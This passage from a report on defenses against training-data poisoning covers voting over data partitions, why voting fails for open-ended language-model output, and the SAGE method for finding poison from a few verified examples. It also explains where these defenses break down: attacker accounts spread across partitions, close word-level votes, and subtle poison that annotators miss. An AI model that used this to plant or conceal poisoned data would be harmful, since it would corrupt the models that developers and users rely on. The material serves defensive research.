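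The models also become less accurate as each one's share of the data shrinks. If a dataset has 50 pictures of a rare dog breed, at least 51 of the 101 models will have none in their training data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a voting method by Levine and Feizi can therefore guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples if it is to keep its accuracy competitive. Total training need not increase, because each example trains only one model, but every answer requires running all 101.

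If the data is grouped by source, so that everything from one uploader goes into the same part, even a completely poisoned file can change only one vote. An attacker with 20 accounts could still reach 20 parts, which is another reason to verify publishers. The models must also start from clean weights, because models fine-tuned from the same poisoned model may all share its fault.

Voting is much harder to apply to open-ended text. If 101 models are asked for a story, they will write 101 different stories, and none will have a majority. The models could instead vote on each word in turn, but many words are often acceptable, so votes can be close. If 30 models choose "cottage", 29 choose "house" and the other 42 split their votes, one model switching from "cottage" to "house" changes the word. Every later vote then follows from a different beginning, so the guarantee for a whole answer is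 only as strong as its closest vote. Subliminal preferences also seem to pass most easily through answers that leave the writer many choices, which is where votes would be closest.

A reward model is a better candidate for voting because it chooses between two answers. Voting could protect individual choices from a few poisoned labels, but it would not guarantee how a language model trained on those choices would behave.

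### Starting from a few confirmed examples

If an investigation has already confirmed some poison, the developer can look for similar examples. *SAGE*, published in October 2026, does this for pictures. It needs only 22 verified examples from the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Two are confirmed poison, and the other 20 are clean, two from each of the ten categories.

A separate network, trained on different pictures, converts each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The method then gives every unverified picture i the score

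gᵢ = Σ e^(τ × similarity(i, j)) × gⱼ / Σ e^(τ × similarity(i, j))

Both sums run over the verified pictures j, and gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for a clean picture. The number τ determines how much more weight the closest matches get. The score is the weighted share of verified pictures that are poison, and SAGE removes any picture that scores at least 0.5.

The tests covered seven clean-label attacks. In three of them, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one particular picture and used no trigger. In these attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average more than 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures. It removed at most 2% of the dataset, but 35% to 51% of the removed pictures were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defense and in at most 5% after the removal. The trained models lost 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points of accuracy.

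SAGE's results were weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, it found 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

The choice of verified examples made a large difference. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of evenly from each category, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures. Errors in verification can be even more damaging. In an earlier test cited in the paper, a different detector relied on 100 supposedly clean pictures, and a single poisoned picture among them made it perform worse than chance.

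Reliable verification also takes a lot of work. In the same earlier research, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poison in attacks that subtly altered pictures without changing their labels. SAGE therefore assumes that a forensic expert has examined each verified example closely.

SAGE has not been tested on text, where both of its requirements would be harder to meet. Nobody could confirm that a correct temperature conversion was poison by reading it, though a provenance record or an attacker's seized files might show that it was. SAGE would also need a similarity measure that captures whatever carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on far more than two poisoned answers, and it still did only somewhat better than guessing.
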